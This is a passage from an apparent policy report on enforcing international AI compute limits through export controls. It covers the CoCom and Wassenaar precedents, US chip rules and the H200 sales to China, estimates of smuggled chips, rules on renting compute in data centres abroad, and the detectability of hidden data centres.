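The table orders the four proposals from least to most centralized.

| Proposal | Main decisions for a common body | Main decisions for each state |
|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | Standards, and which countries meet them | Restrictions on trade with uncertified countries |
| Belfield | Safeguards, and monitoring of who complies | Export licences and national AI regulation |
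| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Thresholds, approved hardware and possibly licences to run chips | Export licences and penalties |
| Scher and colleagues | Training limits, chip sales, inspections and production caps | National law, intelligence gathering and Protective Actions |

The third proposal is the hardest to classify as centralized or decentralized. Its export controls could be the least centralized of all if they closely followed the Wassenaar Arrangement, because governments would agree only on a list of goods. But if a treaty body issued the licences that chips need to keep running, it could shut down data centres around the world, a power at least as great as any in the MIRI draft.

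Even Trager's plan relies on a common body to decide what countries must do and which countries are doing it. Governments could perhaps negotiate the requirements once and write them into a treaty. Compliance would have to be judged again whenever a country changed its laws or came under suspicion, which is hard to do without a common body, as with the Montreal Protocol's exemptions for non-parties.

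### Where diplomacy stands

Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt. They outline a possible path that starts with much smaller steps. The two governments would first issue a joint declaration on responsible AI and promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then set up secure lines between officials and notify each other of large training runs. They would begin negotiating a training ceiling and the monitoring of chip production only in the third stage.

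The US government rejects centralized international control, a position that is hard to reconcile with a foreign veto over sales of American chips. That position may also rule out an agency that certifies countries or inspects data centres. An agreement on the Wassenaar model would conflict with it least, because the United States would keep control of its own export licences.

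## Can supplier states keep to common export controls?

From 1949 to 1994, Western governments coordinated their export controls without a treaty through the Paris-based Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). By the end, it included every NATO country except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. The members agreed to keep weapons, nuclear goods and advanced civilian technology from the Soviet bloc and China. CoCom is the closest precedent for supplier states withholding a technology together and leaving enforcement to national law.

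### CoCom's lists and vetoes

CoCom kept three lists, covering arms, nuclear items and industrial goods with military uses. All members had to agree on what went on the lists. Each government then wrote them into its own law, licensed its own exporters and prosecuted its own offenders. The committee had a small staff and no inspectors, and it couldn't punish anyone.

Members could still allow sales of listed goods if they obtained an exception. A government that wanted to let a company sell a computer to Poland, for example, would tell the committee about the machine, the buyer and the intended use. The other governments would review the request, and any of them could block it. For less sensitive goods, a government could approve the sale itself and inform the others.

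Members could veto each other's sales, but they could not make a government keep following the lists. In the early 1950s the members restricted trade with China more tightly than trade with the Soviet Union. Britain dropped the extra restrictions in 1957 despite American objections, and most of the others soon did the same.

The United States was inconsistent too. In the 1970s it asked for more exceptions than any other member. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, it began to oppose almost all exceptions for the Soviet Union. In *Economic Containment* (1992), the political scientist Michael Mastanduno argues that CoCom worked best when Washington held its own exporters to strict rules, and weakened when it didn't.

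### Toshiba and Kongsberg

CoCom's best-known failure involved machines for making submarine propellers. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Toshiba, sold the Soviet Union large milling machines that could cut metal along nine axes at once. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms company, supplied the computer controls. CoCom's rules prohibited the sale, so Toshiba Machine told the Japanese government that it was exporting a simpler model.

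An employee of a trading company involved in the deal reported it to CoCom in 1985. Japanese officials questioned Toshiba Machine and accepted its denial. They acted only after the United States supplied more evidence and the case became public in 1987.

The US Congress responded in 1988 by banning imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company for three years and barring both parent companies from US government contracts for the same period. Japan prosecuted those responsible and raised its penalties for illegal exports. American officials blamed the machines for quieter Soviet submarines, but the submarines had begun getting quieter before the machines arrived.

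CoCom neither detected nor punished the sale to the Soviet Union. An informant revealed it, and the United States, CoCom's most powerful member, penalized foreign companies under its own law. The penalties worked because Toshiba sold far more to Americans than to the Soviet Union.

Historians disagree about how much CoCom achieved. Gunnar Adler-Karlsson's *Western Economic Warfare* (1968) concluded that the early embargo had done little to slow Soviet economic or military growth. The Soviet bloc later fell years behind in computing, which suggests that the controls on advanced electronics had more effect. But Soviet planners also ran their computer industry badly and chose to copy old IBM designs, so it is hard to say how much of the gap CoCom caused.

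### Why chip controls bypassed the Wassenaar Arrangement

CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, dates from 1996. Its members still agree on common lists, but none can veto another's sale.

Even agreeing on the lists is slow. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that every member must consent to a new entry and that members can usually add entries only once a year. Adding one can take up to three years even under favourable conditions. If the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would grow nearly sixteenfold over three years.

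Russia is a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement and can block any addition to its control list. CoCom's members could agree on a list partly because the states they were targeting weren't members. Wassenaar's founding document also rules out measures directed against any state or group of states, so the arrangement is poorly suited to an embargo on holdouts.

The United States imposed its October 2022 chip controls alone, then persuaded the Netherlands and Japan to adopt some of their own. Like-minded governments also coordinate informally in a group that CSIS calls "Wassenaar minus one". Supplier states enforcing a compute limit would probably need a similar group, with membership based on who makes the chips and who accepts the limit.

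### How US law reaches a factory in Taiwan

Suppose a Chinese company designs an AI chip and orders it from a factory in Taiwan. The foreign direct product rule works as follows:

1. The factory uses American software or equipment that US export rules cover.
2. US law treats the finished chip as a direct product of that technology and claims authority over it.
3. The factory has to check the chip's destination, buyer and use, because the rule applies only to some of them.
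4. If the rule applies, the factory needs a US licence to ship the chip, and US officials may start from a presumption that they will refuse.
5. If the factory ships without a licence, the US government can penalise it or cut off the American tools and parts it needs.

Steinfeld, in *Chips, China and Choke Points*, counts eight versions of the rule, most of which the Commerce Department wrote after 2018. The department can add versions for particular companies or industries without asking Congress. In August 2020 it extended the rule to foreign-made items that used US technology and were meant for Huawei's products. In December 2024 it added two more versions, one of which covers chipmaking equipment.

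The equipment version applies to any machine that contains a US-origin chip, and a chip counts as US-origin if American machines helped make it. CSIS concludes that this definition covers effectively every chip. South Korean companies therefore need US permission to ship certain chipmaking machines and high-bandwidth memory from South Korea to China. South Korea could win an exemption by adopting equivalent controls, so the rule also puts pressure on allied governments.

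The rule can take effect quickly. In November 2026 the US government made it harder for foreign factories to show that advanced chips designed by Chinese companies need no licence, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Samsung and TSMC then halted some shipments to Chinese customers while they waited for US licences, according to a Financial Times report cited in Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*.

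Allied governments haven't always accepted such claims. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline with equipment made using American technology. Even Margaret Thatcher's government in Britain backed its companies against the order, and the administration withdrew it within months.

Companies can also try to design products without American parts. After the United States tightened its controls on satellites in 1999, the European manufacturer Thales Alenia Space marketed satellites with no controlled American components, which Chinese rockets could launch. A chipmaker would find this much harder, because it would have to replace American design software and factory equipment as well as parts.

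Under a rule that applies only above 25 per cent American content, a manufacturer can escape by cutting its share from 30 to 20 per cent. Under the December 2024 change, any American content counts, so the manufacturer would have to remove all of it. The broader rule is therefore hard to evade at first, but it gives foreign companies and governments more reason to build a supply chain without the United States.

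### What allies can do under their own laws

CSIS finds that allies generally have the legal power to restrict exports of advanced chips and chipmaking machines. In the European Union, this power belongs to the member states, which may control unlisted goods for reasons of public security. The Netherlands used it in 2023 to require licences for more chipmaking equipment. Japan did the same for 23 types of equipment under a 1949 law.

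Allied laws are much weaker on unlisted goods, and on listed goods after they leave the country. The table summarises the CSIS survey, which covers the European Union, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and China.

| Power | United States | Allies | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require licences for goods outside the international lists | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Restrict sales to named companies | Yes | Limited in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan; EU states must use sanctions law | Yes |
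| Restrict unlisted goods because of their use | Yes, including use in making advanced chips | Mostly weapons of mass destruction and military uses | Yes, on broad national-security grounds |
| Control foreign-made goods | Yes | No meaningful equivalent | Yes |

The United States also requires its citizens to get a licence before helping Chinese factories make advanced chips. Allied export laws cover such help only if it contributes to weapons of mass destruction, although South Korea and Taiwan restrict some of this work through other laws.

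In 2019, Japan began requiring individual licences for exports of certain chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. Japanese companies legally moved production to subsidiaries in South Korea, where the licences didn't apply, and this defeated much of the purpose of the controls. Supplier states enforcing a compute limit would have the same problem if a chipmaker could move production to a country outside the agreement.

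Governments can be slow to act even when they have the power to do so. Japan and the Netherlands announced their equipment controls in March 2023, but Japan's took effect in July and the Dutch ones in September. Chinese companies used the delay to stockpile equipment. CSIS cites Chinese customs data showing that imports of chipmaking equipment reached $5 billion in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022. Most of the equipment came from the Netherlands and Japan.

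The allied controls were also narrower than the American ones. Kevin Wolf, a former US export-control official, told the Senate that Japanese and Dutch companies would still be able to sell China things that their American competitors couldn't. Japan also had no policy of refusing licences by default. US companies can reasonably complain that such differences shift their business to foreign rivals, and these complaints make the US controls harder to sustain.

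### The incentive to sell

Nvidia lobbied for months to sell the H200 to China, although it had little trouble finding other customers. It sold $2.4 billion worth of H200s there in the quarter ending 25 October 2026. That was about 2.2 per cent of its data-centre revenue, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants despite Pentagon*. Chinese companies had asked for far more chips than they received, so the lost sales were probably much larger.

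Governments also have reasons to allow sales. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked exports of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls, but in July it agreed to allow them again. Hawkins (2025) reports in *Nvidia, AMD to restart AI chip sales to China after US export* that Washington had also lifted new restrictions on chip-design software in return for Chinese exports of rare-earth minerals. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the H20 controls a "negotiating chip". Chip controls could therefore be traded for other concessions, and China could use its rare-earth exports to press for looser controls.

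The H200 policy also gave the US government a direct financial interest in continuing to grant exceptions, since it takes 25 per cent. If that share applied to the full $2.4 billion, the government would have earned $600 million in three months from exports it had previously refused to license.

Officials also defended the sales on strategic grounds. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, argued that controlled H200 exports would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. The hope is that Chinese developers who use American chips will remain dependent on them. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, see no sign that the policy has changed China's plans to replace American chips with its own.

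### The H200 decision

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, and AMD its comparable MI325X, to approved Chinese customers. The H200 computes as fast as an H100 but has more and faster memory, so it can train large models well. According to press reports quoted in a letter from the House Select Committee on China (2025), White House officials had been impressed by a Huawei system that performed as well as one of Nvidia's best, and they expected Huawei to be able to make "a few million" of its own AI chips in 2026.

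The committee objected that Huawei matched Nvidia only by linking a much larger number of weaker chips. Tang and Tran cite researchers who estimated that the new policy would let China buy just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips they expected Chinese factories to make that year. The two sides may not have counted the same chips, but they disagreed about whether China already had a substitute for Nvidia's. The embargo was costing Nvidia sales for little benefit if China had one, but otherwise the United States was about to supply most of what China lacked.

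The formal rule followed in January. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. It set several conditions:

- Shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half the number shipped to users in the United States.
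- Exports may not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from American users.
- The buyer must screen its customers and prevent unauthorised remote use.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample of each shipment.

The easier review applies only to chips shipped from the United States. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips have to pass through the United States first, where the government can collect its 25 per cent as a tariff.

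China's allowance would grow as American purchases grew. If American users received two million H200s, Chinese users could receive one million. A compute limit would need an absolute ceiling instead of this relative cap. Tang and Tran also doubt that US officials can check how a buyer uses its chips once they are in China, where companies can pass them on through intermediaries.

Nvidia's top lawyer told a congressional committee that the Commerce Department had shared its draft conditions with the company. Nvidia then collected edits from its customers Alibaba and ByteDance and passed on their position to the department, according to Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US on planned* (2026). It isn't clear whether the department adopted any of the edits. The department called such consultation with licence applicants a longstanding practice.

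### 879,868 approvals and few deliveries

On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the export-control law to publish some licensing records, which are normally confidential. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and the government approved more than 879,000. Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* gives the exact figure as 879,868.

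Between December 2025 and May 2026, the Commerce Department approved about a quarter of the chips requested and refused or held back the rest. Alibaba received approval for 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 chips it sought, Tencent for all 150,000 it requested, Baidu for 43,000 and the carmaker BYD for 4,000. These four companies account for 31 per cent of the approved chips, and the Pentagon now lists all of them as linked to the Chinese military. Only Tencent was on the list when the Commerce Department approved its licences, according to Business Today.

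The approved chips had about the computing power of 880,000 H100s, or somewhat more because AMD's chip is faster. That is nearly 80 per cent of the 1.12 million chips that Koopmanschap and Barten attributed to China. In a single cluster, the approved chips could have completed a 10²⁷ FLOP run in about five weeks, assuming, as before, 16-bit numbers and 40 per cent of peak speed. One supplier state's licensing decisions over six months could therefore have let China exceed even the highest ceiling in the draft agreements.

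Far fewer chips seem to have reached their users. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports that about ten companies had permission to buy H200s by May, but none had received any. Kessler told Congress in July that there had been "very few shipments", according to FDD's *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers Pose a Serious* (2026), a brief from a think tank that opposes the sales. Nvidia's sales rose in the following months. On 17 November the company announced that it had stopped shipping H200s to China and had no plans to resume.

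China's government was the main obstacle to H200 imports, which it restricted to reduce the country's dependence on American technology, even though Chinese companies wanted more computing power. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Several big Chinese internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each. A cluster of that size can complete a 10²⁵ FLOP training run in a month.

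Beijing could change its mind at any time. The chips in Hong Kong had already left American territory, so the US government could no longer stop them at its own border. A holdout that turns down chips to protect its own industry is free to accept them later, though its refusal may make an embargo appear to be working.

### Can a dominant state replace a central body?

The United States already does some of the work that a central body would do. It writes lists of controlled goods, decides on exceptions and punishes foreign companies, and it can do this much faster than an organisation that needs consensus.

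CSIS argues that the United States doesn't control every chokepoint and can't succeed unless its allies also change their behaviour. A US official acknowledged after the October 2022 controls that they would lose effectiveness if other countries didn't join. The foreign direct product rule fills some of the gaps, but it depends on other countries continuing to use American technology and being willing to tolerate the rule.

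The more serious problem is that nobody can overrule the United States when it grants an exception. The Netherlands or Japan could have vetoed the H200 sales under CoCom's procedure, but they had no vote under the present system. The licensing figures became public only because an American politician released them. A dominant state that can enforce limits on others therefore can't credibly promise to limit itself.

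Allies could acquire some of this power by adopting their own versions of the foreign direct product rule. Every advanced AI chip is made with ASML's machines, so a Dutch version could in principle claim authority over Nvidia's chips. No ally has such a rule, and using one against the United States would risk retaliation, to which ASML is exposed because it depends on American parts.

### Six changes in twenty months

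Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that allies need a stable American position to follow and haven't had one. The Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan have to plan their industries around American rules that may soon change. Since the spring of 2025, some of the main changes have tightened those rules and others have loosened them.

| Date | US decision | Effect on chip exports |
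|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Blocks H20 sales to China without a licence | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Announces the end of the AI Diffusion Rule, which was to control chip exports worldwide | Looser |
| July 2025 | Promises licences for the H20 | Looser |
| December 2025 | Announces H200 sales to China | Looser |
| January 2026 | Adopts case-by-case review for the H200 | Looser |
| November 2026 | Restricts remote access and adds licence requirements for five countries | Tighter |

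American politicians also disagree. The White House opposed a bill to restrict chip exports, but the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for it in January 2026, according to Roll Call (2026). In November, Trump intervened to save the career of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. BNN Bloomberg's *Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia fuels Washington fight over China's chip access* (2026) reports that this intensified the dispute over chips and China.

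American policy has been steadier than this list suggests. The January rule kept the presumption of denial for chips above the H200's class, and the disputes were mostly about where to draw the line below them. But a compute limit depends on where that line is, and moving it once made nearly 880,000 chips eligible for export.

Some of the instability may come from the lack of an agreed goal. Tang and Tran write that the United States has never settled whether it wants to cap China's AI capability, slow its growth or merely influence how it develops. Each aim justifies a different policy on the H200. A compute limit would at least define what the controls have to prevent, so other governments could tell when an exception broke the agreement. The incentives that led to the H200 sales would remain, and allies would still need to see one another's licensing decisions to know whether a supplier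 was complying.

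## How much computing power gets past export controls?

Chinese companies also obtain computing power that no export licence covers, by using smuggled chips and by renting chips in data centres abroad. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate leaves out chips rented abroad.

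The median figure is about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power. On the assumptions used earlier, though, 660,000 H100s in one cluster would perform 10²⁷ FLOP in about six weeks, and even 290,000 would take only a little over three months. In practice the smuggled chips are divided among many buyers, which does much more to prevent breaches of a high limit than of a low one.

### Two ways to count smuggled chips

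Epoch AI made two estimates of chip smuggling into China, one based on chips leaving the legal supply chain and the other on chips reaching users in China.

Epoch AI bases its estimate of departures on indictments and investigative journalism. The known cases from 2024 and 2025 involve about 157,000 chips with the computing power of 282,000 H100s, and two cases account for almost nine-tenths of that power. Epoch AI discounts these figures because courts haven't tested most of the allegations and some of the chips may never have reached China. It then scales the result up to allow for undetected smuggling, assuming that between 10 and 80 per cent of diverted computing power has been detected, with a median of 25 per cent. The resulting estimate is 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a range from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

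The detection rate affects the result of this calculation more than any other input, since a rate of 10 per cent implies eight times as much smuggling as a rate of 80 per cent. Epoch AI based its estimate of the rate partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25 per cent) and corporate fraud (33 per cent). It argues that the rate should be higher than for drug smuggling, because investigators who catch a repeat offender can also uncover earlier shipments. This argument is reasonable, but it relies on analogy rather than measurements of chip smuggling.

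Epoch AI estimated how many export-controlled chips reached China in 2024 by multiplying the number of sellers there by the number of chips each one sells. Chinese law doesn't forbid the sale of chips under US export controls, so sellers advertise and reporters can interview them. Epoch AI assumed between 38 and 150 sellers, each handling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, and added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. The resulting estimate is 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

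Epoch AI averaged the two estimates, giving more weight to the departures estimate. It acknowledges that averaging narrows the range. This would be justified if the estimates were independent, but some cases appear in both and both depend on journalists' reports, so the true range of uncertainty is probably wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million.

### How the estimates have grown

Later estimates build on one by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S* (2025) puts the number of chips smuggled in 2024 between 10,000 and several hundred thousand. As one check, CNAS describes a search of three Chinese online marketplaces that found 132 listings for controlled chips. Sellers who mentioned their stock claimed about 1,200 chips per listing for servers and 400 for separate cards, which implies a total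 of around 100,000 H100s. CNAS calls these data patchy and likely unreliable. Sellers may exaggerate, and several may advertise the same chips.

An analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, extended the CNAS estimate to 2025. The table gives the medians and 90 per cent ranges that Epoch AI reports for all three, in thousands.

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
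| CNAS | 2024 | 136 (17–772) | 103 (13–599) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169 (66–440) | 159 (64–419) |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216 (123–388) | 312 (176–565) |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280 (110–751) | 480 (189–1,289) |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 378 (191–1,012) | 452 (194–1,300) |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 466 (211–1,086) | 663 (294–1,593) |

Epoch AI's total is 23 per cent higher than ChinaTalk's in chips but 47 per cent higher in computing power, because Epoch AI assumes that more of the smuggled chips were Nvidia's newer Blackwell models. The rough agreement between the estimates provides less support than it appears to, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI's estimate of arrivals follows the CNAS method.

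Epoch AI used to think that far fewer chips were smuggled. Its *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* assumed that smugglers had moved tens of thousands of high-performance chips, compared with about a million weaker Nvidia chips that China received legally in 2024.

Trade statistics offer a more independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents at the price in the largest smuggling case. The gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling but doesn't prove it, because two countries' trade figures rarely match exactly and not every server contains AI chips.

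Purchasing records show far less computing power getting past the controls. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026, for $1.7 million. These figures are firm minimums, but they cover only one type of buyer and are little help in estimating the total.

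China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own factories at the end of 2025. Smuggled chips made up roughly a third of its total on Epoch AI's median estimate, about a fifth at the low end and more than half at the high end. An inspector relying on sales records would miss all the smuggled chips.

Smuggling makes chips more expensive, which hurts a company more than it hurts a government. In one case in Epoch AI's database, buyers paid $103 million for about 2,000 H100-equivalents, roughly twice the manufacturer's price. At that rate, the roughly 750 H100s needed to finish a 10²⁴ FLOP training run in 39 days would cost about $39 million. The 80,000 needed to finish a 10²⁷ FLOP run within a year would cost about $4 billion, and a purchase that large would be much harder to hide.

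### Three investigations

In December 2025 the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Texas announced the results of Operation Gatekeeper, a smuggling investigation, in *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*. A Houston company and its owner pleaded guilty to smuggling. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Shutdown Of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025) puts the value of the H100 and H200 chips at $160 million or more. Prosecutors said that buyers hid who the real customer was and that the goods were concealed in the paperwork. They announced the case on the same day President Trump opened H200 sales to China.

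The $160 million includes attempted exports. Epoch AI counts only 1,776 H100s from the guilty pleas as having reached China. Investigators also seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Even so, a cluster of 1,776 H100s could complete a 10²⁴ FLOP training run in about 16 days.

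A much larger case became public in March 2026. FDD's *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026) reports that prosecutors charged three people connected with Super Micro Computer, an American server maker. They allegedly sent servers worth $2.5 billion to a front company that passed them on to China. The indictment specifically alleges that $510 million worth reached China within about two months in 2025, and that most of the front company's servers went there. Epoch AI therefore assumes that at least half of the $2.5 billion worth did. Even a conviction might not establish the number of chips.

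The third investigation concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but that Nvidia had found equipment containing only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The 50,000 missing chips would have the computing power of about 111,000 H100s, enough for a 10²⁷ FLOP training run in under nine months. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them went to China.

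US officials have published a timeline of the Megaspeed case, summarised in Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026), but have announced no charges against the company. The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024, asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025 and inspected Megaspeed with the Singaporean authorities in June. Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list that month, and the Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation. Megaspeed says its business is lawful, and Singapore is still investigating it separately, according to HK01's *美商務部聯手司法部查Megaspeed 澄清調查遭拖延傳聞*.

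At least five months passed between the start of the investigation and the inspection. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reports that Senator Maria Cantwell accused the Commerce Department of delaying restrictions on Megaspeed despite repeated warnings. In five months, a cluster of 750 H100s could complete three runs that a 10²⁴ ceiling would forbid.

### How many people check?

The Bureau of Industry and Security uses end-use checks to verify what happens to American goods abroad. In these checks, officials visit the buyer and look for the goods. In 2024 the bureau had only about a dozen export control officers posted abroad, and one of them covered Southeast Asia. These officers handle all controlled goods, not just chips. Other officials help in some places, such as Singapore, but a visit usually requires the host government's consent.

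Prosecutions have become more common. The joint statement on Megaspeed counts 17 defendants in six investigations of chip smuggling, and the Commerce Department claims an eighteenfold rise in fines across export-control cases since the Biden administration. These figures measure enforcement effort, and they would also rise if smuggling increased. They can't show what share of smuggled chips the authorities stopped.

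Checks by sellers are a weak substitute. In one case that Epoch AI cites, a broker arranged a $120 million order of smuggled chips for a Chinese appliance company. Nvidia's support system flagged the order only as a customer service matter, and because the order was so large, Nvidia sent staff to make sure the equipment was properly installed.

### Renting abroad what a company may not import

A developer can train a model on chips in another country by sending data and instructions to a data centre over the internet and receiving the finished model the same way. No chip crosses a border, so customs officers can't stop this.

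For years the Bureau of Industry and Security advised that renting out computing power was outside its rules, because the provider shipped no goods, software or technology to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes that advice. A rule from October 2023 required a licence for chips exported "for an entity" based in China, but it did not expressly mention rented computing power.

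National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of American AI chips, partly to serve customers in China. Cantwell cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained models on advanced Nvidia chips abroad. The New York Times described a Malaysian data centre, due to open in 2027, that is expected to supply a Chinese technology company with hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia servers, according to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its 'no sell'*.

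The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened its position in steps. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes guidance from June 2026 that supplying advanced chips to Chinese-headquartered companies requires a license anywhere in the world. Data centres acting in good faith could keep using the chips they already had until further notice.

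Access to rented chips is easier to cut off than access to smuggled ones, which stay in China once they arrive. The data centre's operator can see the customer's account and switch it off, so a supplier state with influence over the operator can end the access at once.

### What the November 2026 rule requires

Exporters now need a licence for chips they know are bound for a foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies more than 12,000,000 TPP. The interim final rule, which the bureau released on 16 November 2026, treats companies from Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo, and subsidiaries whose ultimate parent is in one of those places, the same way.

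Dividing the capacity between buildings doesn't avoid the threshold. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that separate sites count as "linked data centers" if a physical or digital network lets them operate as a single pool. The rule also applies to a customer outside China that trains a model for a Chinese company.

Most of the work falls on sellers. Suppose an American company sells servers to a data centre in Japan:

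- The seller has to obtain evidence of how the data centre checks its customers, including who owns or controls them.
- If the data centre can't or won't provide it, the law presumes that the seller knows of a forbidden use. The seller has to resolve the doubt or apply for a licence.
- If the seller ships without a licence, it has to warn the data centre that a later change to a restricted use needs US permission.
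- If the data centre later takes on a Chinese customer above the threshold, that change counts as a transfer of the chips and needs a licence of its own.

Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says that officials will review applications case by case. Companies can therefore exceed the threshold if they obtain a licence.

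The new licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil exempts recipients with American headquarters or an American parent if the exporter files monthly reports. Holland & Knight adds that the United Arab Emirates has a separate licence requirement, with an exception for approved companies.

The new control leaves two gaps. It exempts computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops, if the supplier reports it. According to National Law Review, it also covers only data centres outside the United States, because chips installed inside the country have not been exported. As written, it therefore does not stop a Chinese company from renting the same amount of computing power in Texas.

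The rule's legal basis is uncertain too. WilmerHale notes that the bureau had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it power over remote access, but Congress has not passed it. The bureau now maintains that the 2023 rule always required a licence when a Chinese company was the main user of the exported chips. Data centres that relied on the earlier advice may therefore have broken the law without knowing it.

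### What 12 million TPP would mean for a compute limit

The threshold equals the computing power of about 758 H100s, a cluster with a peak speed of 7.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40 per cent utilisation it performs 3 × 10¹⁷. The time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP is:

10²⁴ ÷ (3 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 3.3 million seconds, or about 39 days

A customer could therefore rent slightly less computing power than the threshold, without the exporter needing a licence, and exceed a limit of 10²⁴ operations in under six weeks. For such a run to take a year, the threshold would have to fall to about 1.3 million TPP, or 80 H100s. Even then, the customer could still exceed the limit by running the chips for longer, because the threshold caps speed and not total operations.

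The present threshold would work fairly well for a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, since a customer just below it would need about 13 months to reach that limit. For a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, regulators could set the threshold about a hundred times higher, and a customer just below it would still need more than a year.

The rule was not designed to enforce a compute limit, so companies from Brazil, France or the United States can rent as much computing power as they like. A compute agreement would have to apply the threshold to every customer and count each one's use over time. The useful precedent is that data centres and their suppliers must know who is using the chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government needs such customer checks even to enforce its existing rules.

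### New chips are easier to track than hidden ones are to find

Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the limit falls, while tracking new chips remains technically feasible.

An inspector records each chip at the factory and follows it through testing and packaging to a monitored data centre. Suppliers refuse to transfer chips anywhere else, and a factory that can't account for its output has to stop production. Few companies make advanced chips, so inspectors have few places to watch, and they track every chip whether the limit on computing power is high or low. Koopmanschap and Barten concede that a violator who needs fewer chips can steal enough of them more easily, but they see no particular number at which tracking fails.

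A hidden facility has to be found from outside, and the smaller it is, the less there is to see. The table combines their account of the visible signs with the time each facility would need for a 10²⁴ run.

| Facility | Power | Visible cooling equipment | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for so small a building | 3 days |
| 1,000 H100s | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | 29 days |
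| 100 H100s | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container | 10 months |

In the satellite study mentioned earlier, Joshua Clymer tested a program that recognises data centres in images. It found every facility above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones, which drew 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Four is a small sample, and intelligence agencies may do better.

Electricity records have the same weakness. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts. Millions of ordinary businesses also use about as much electricity as a 100-chip facility.

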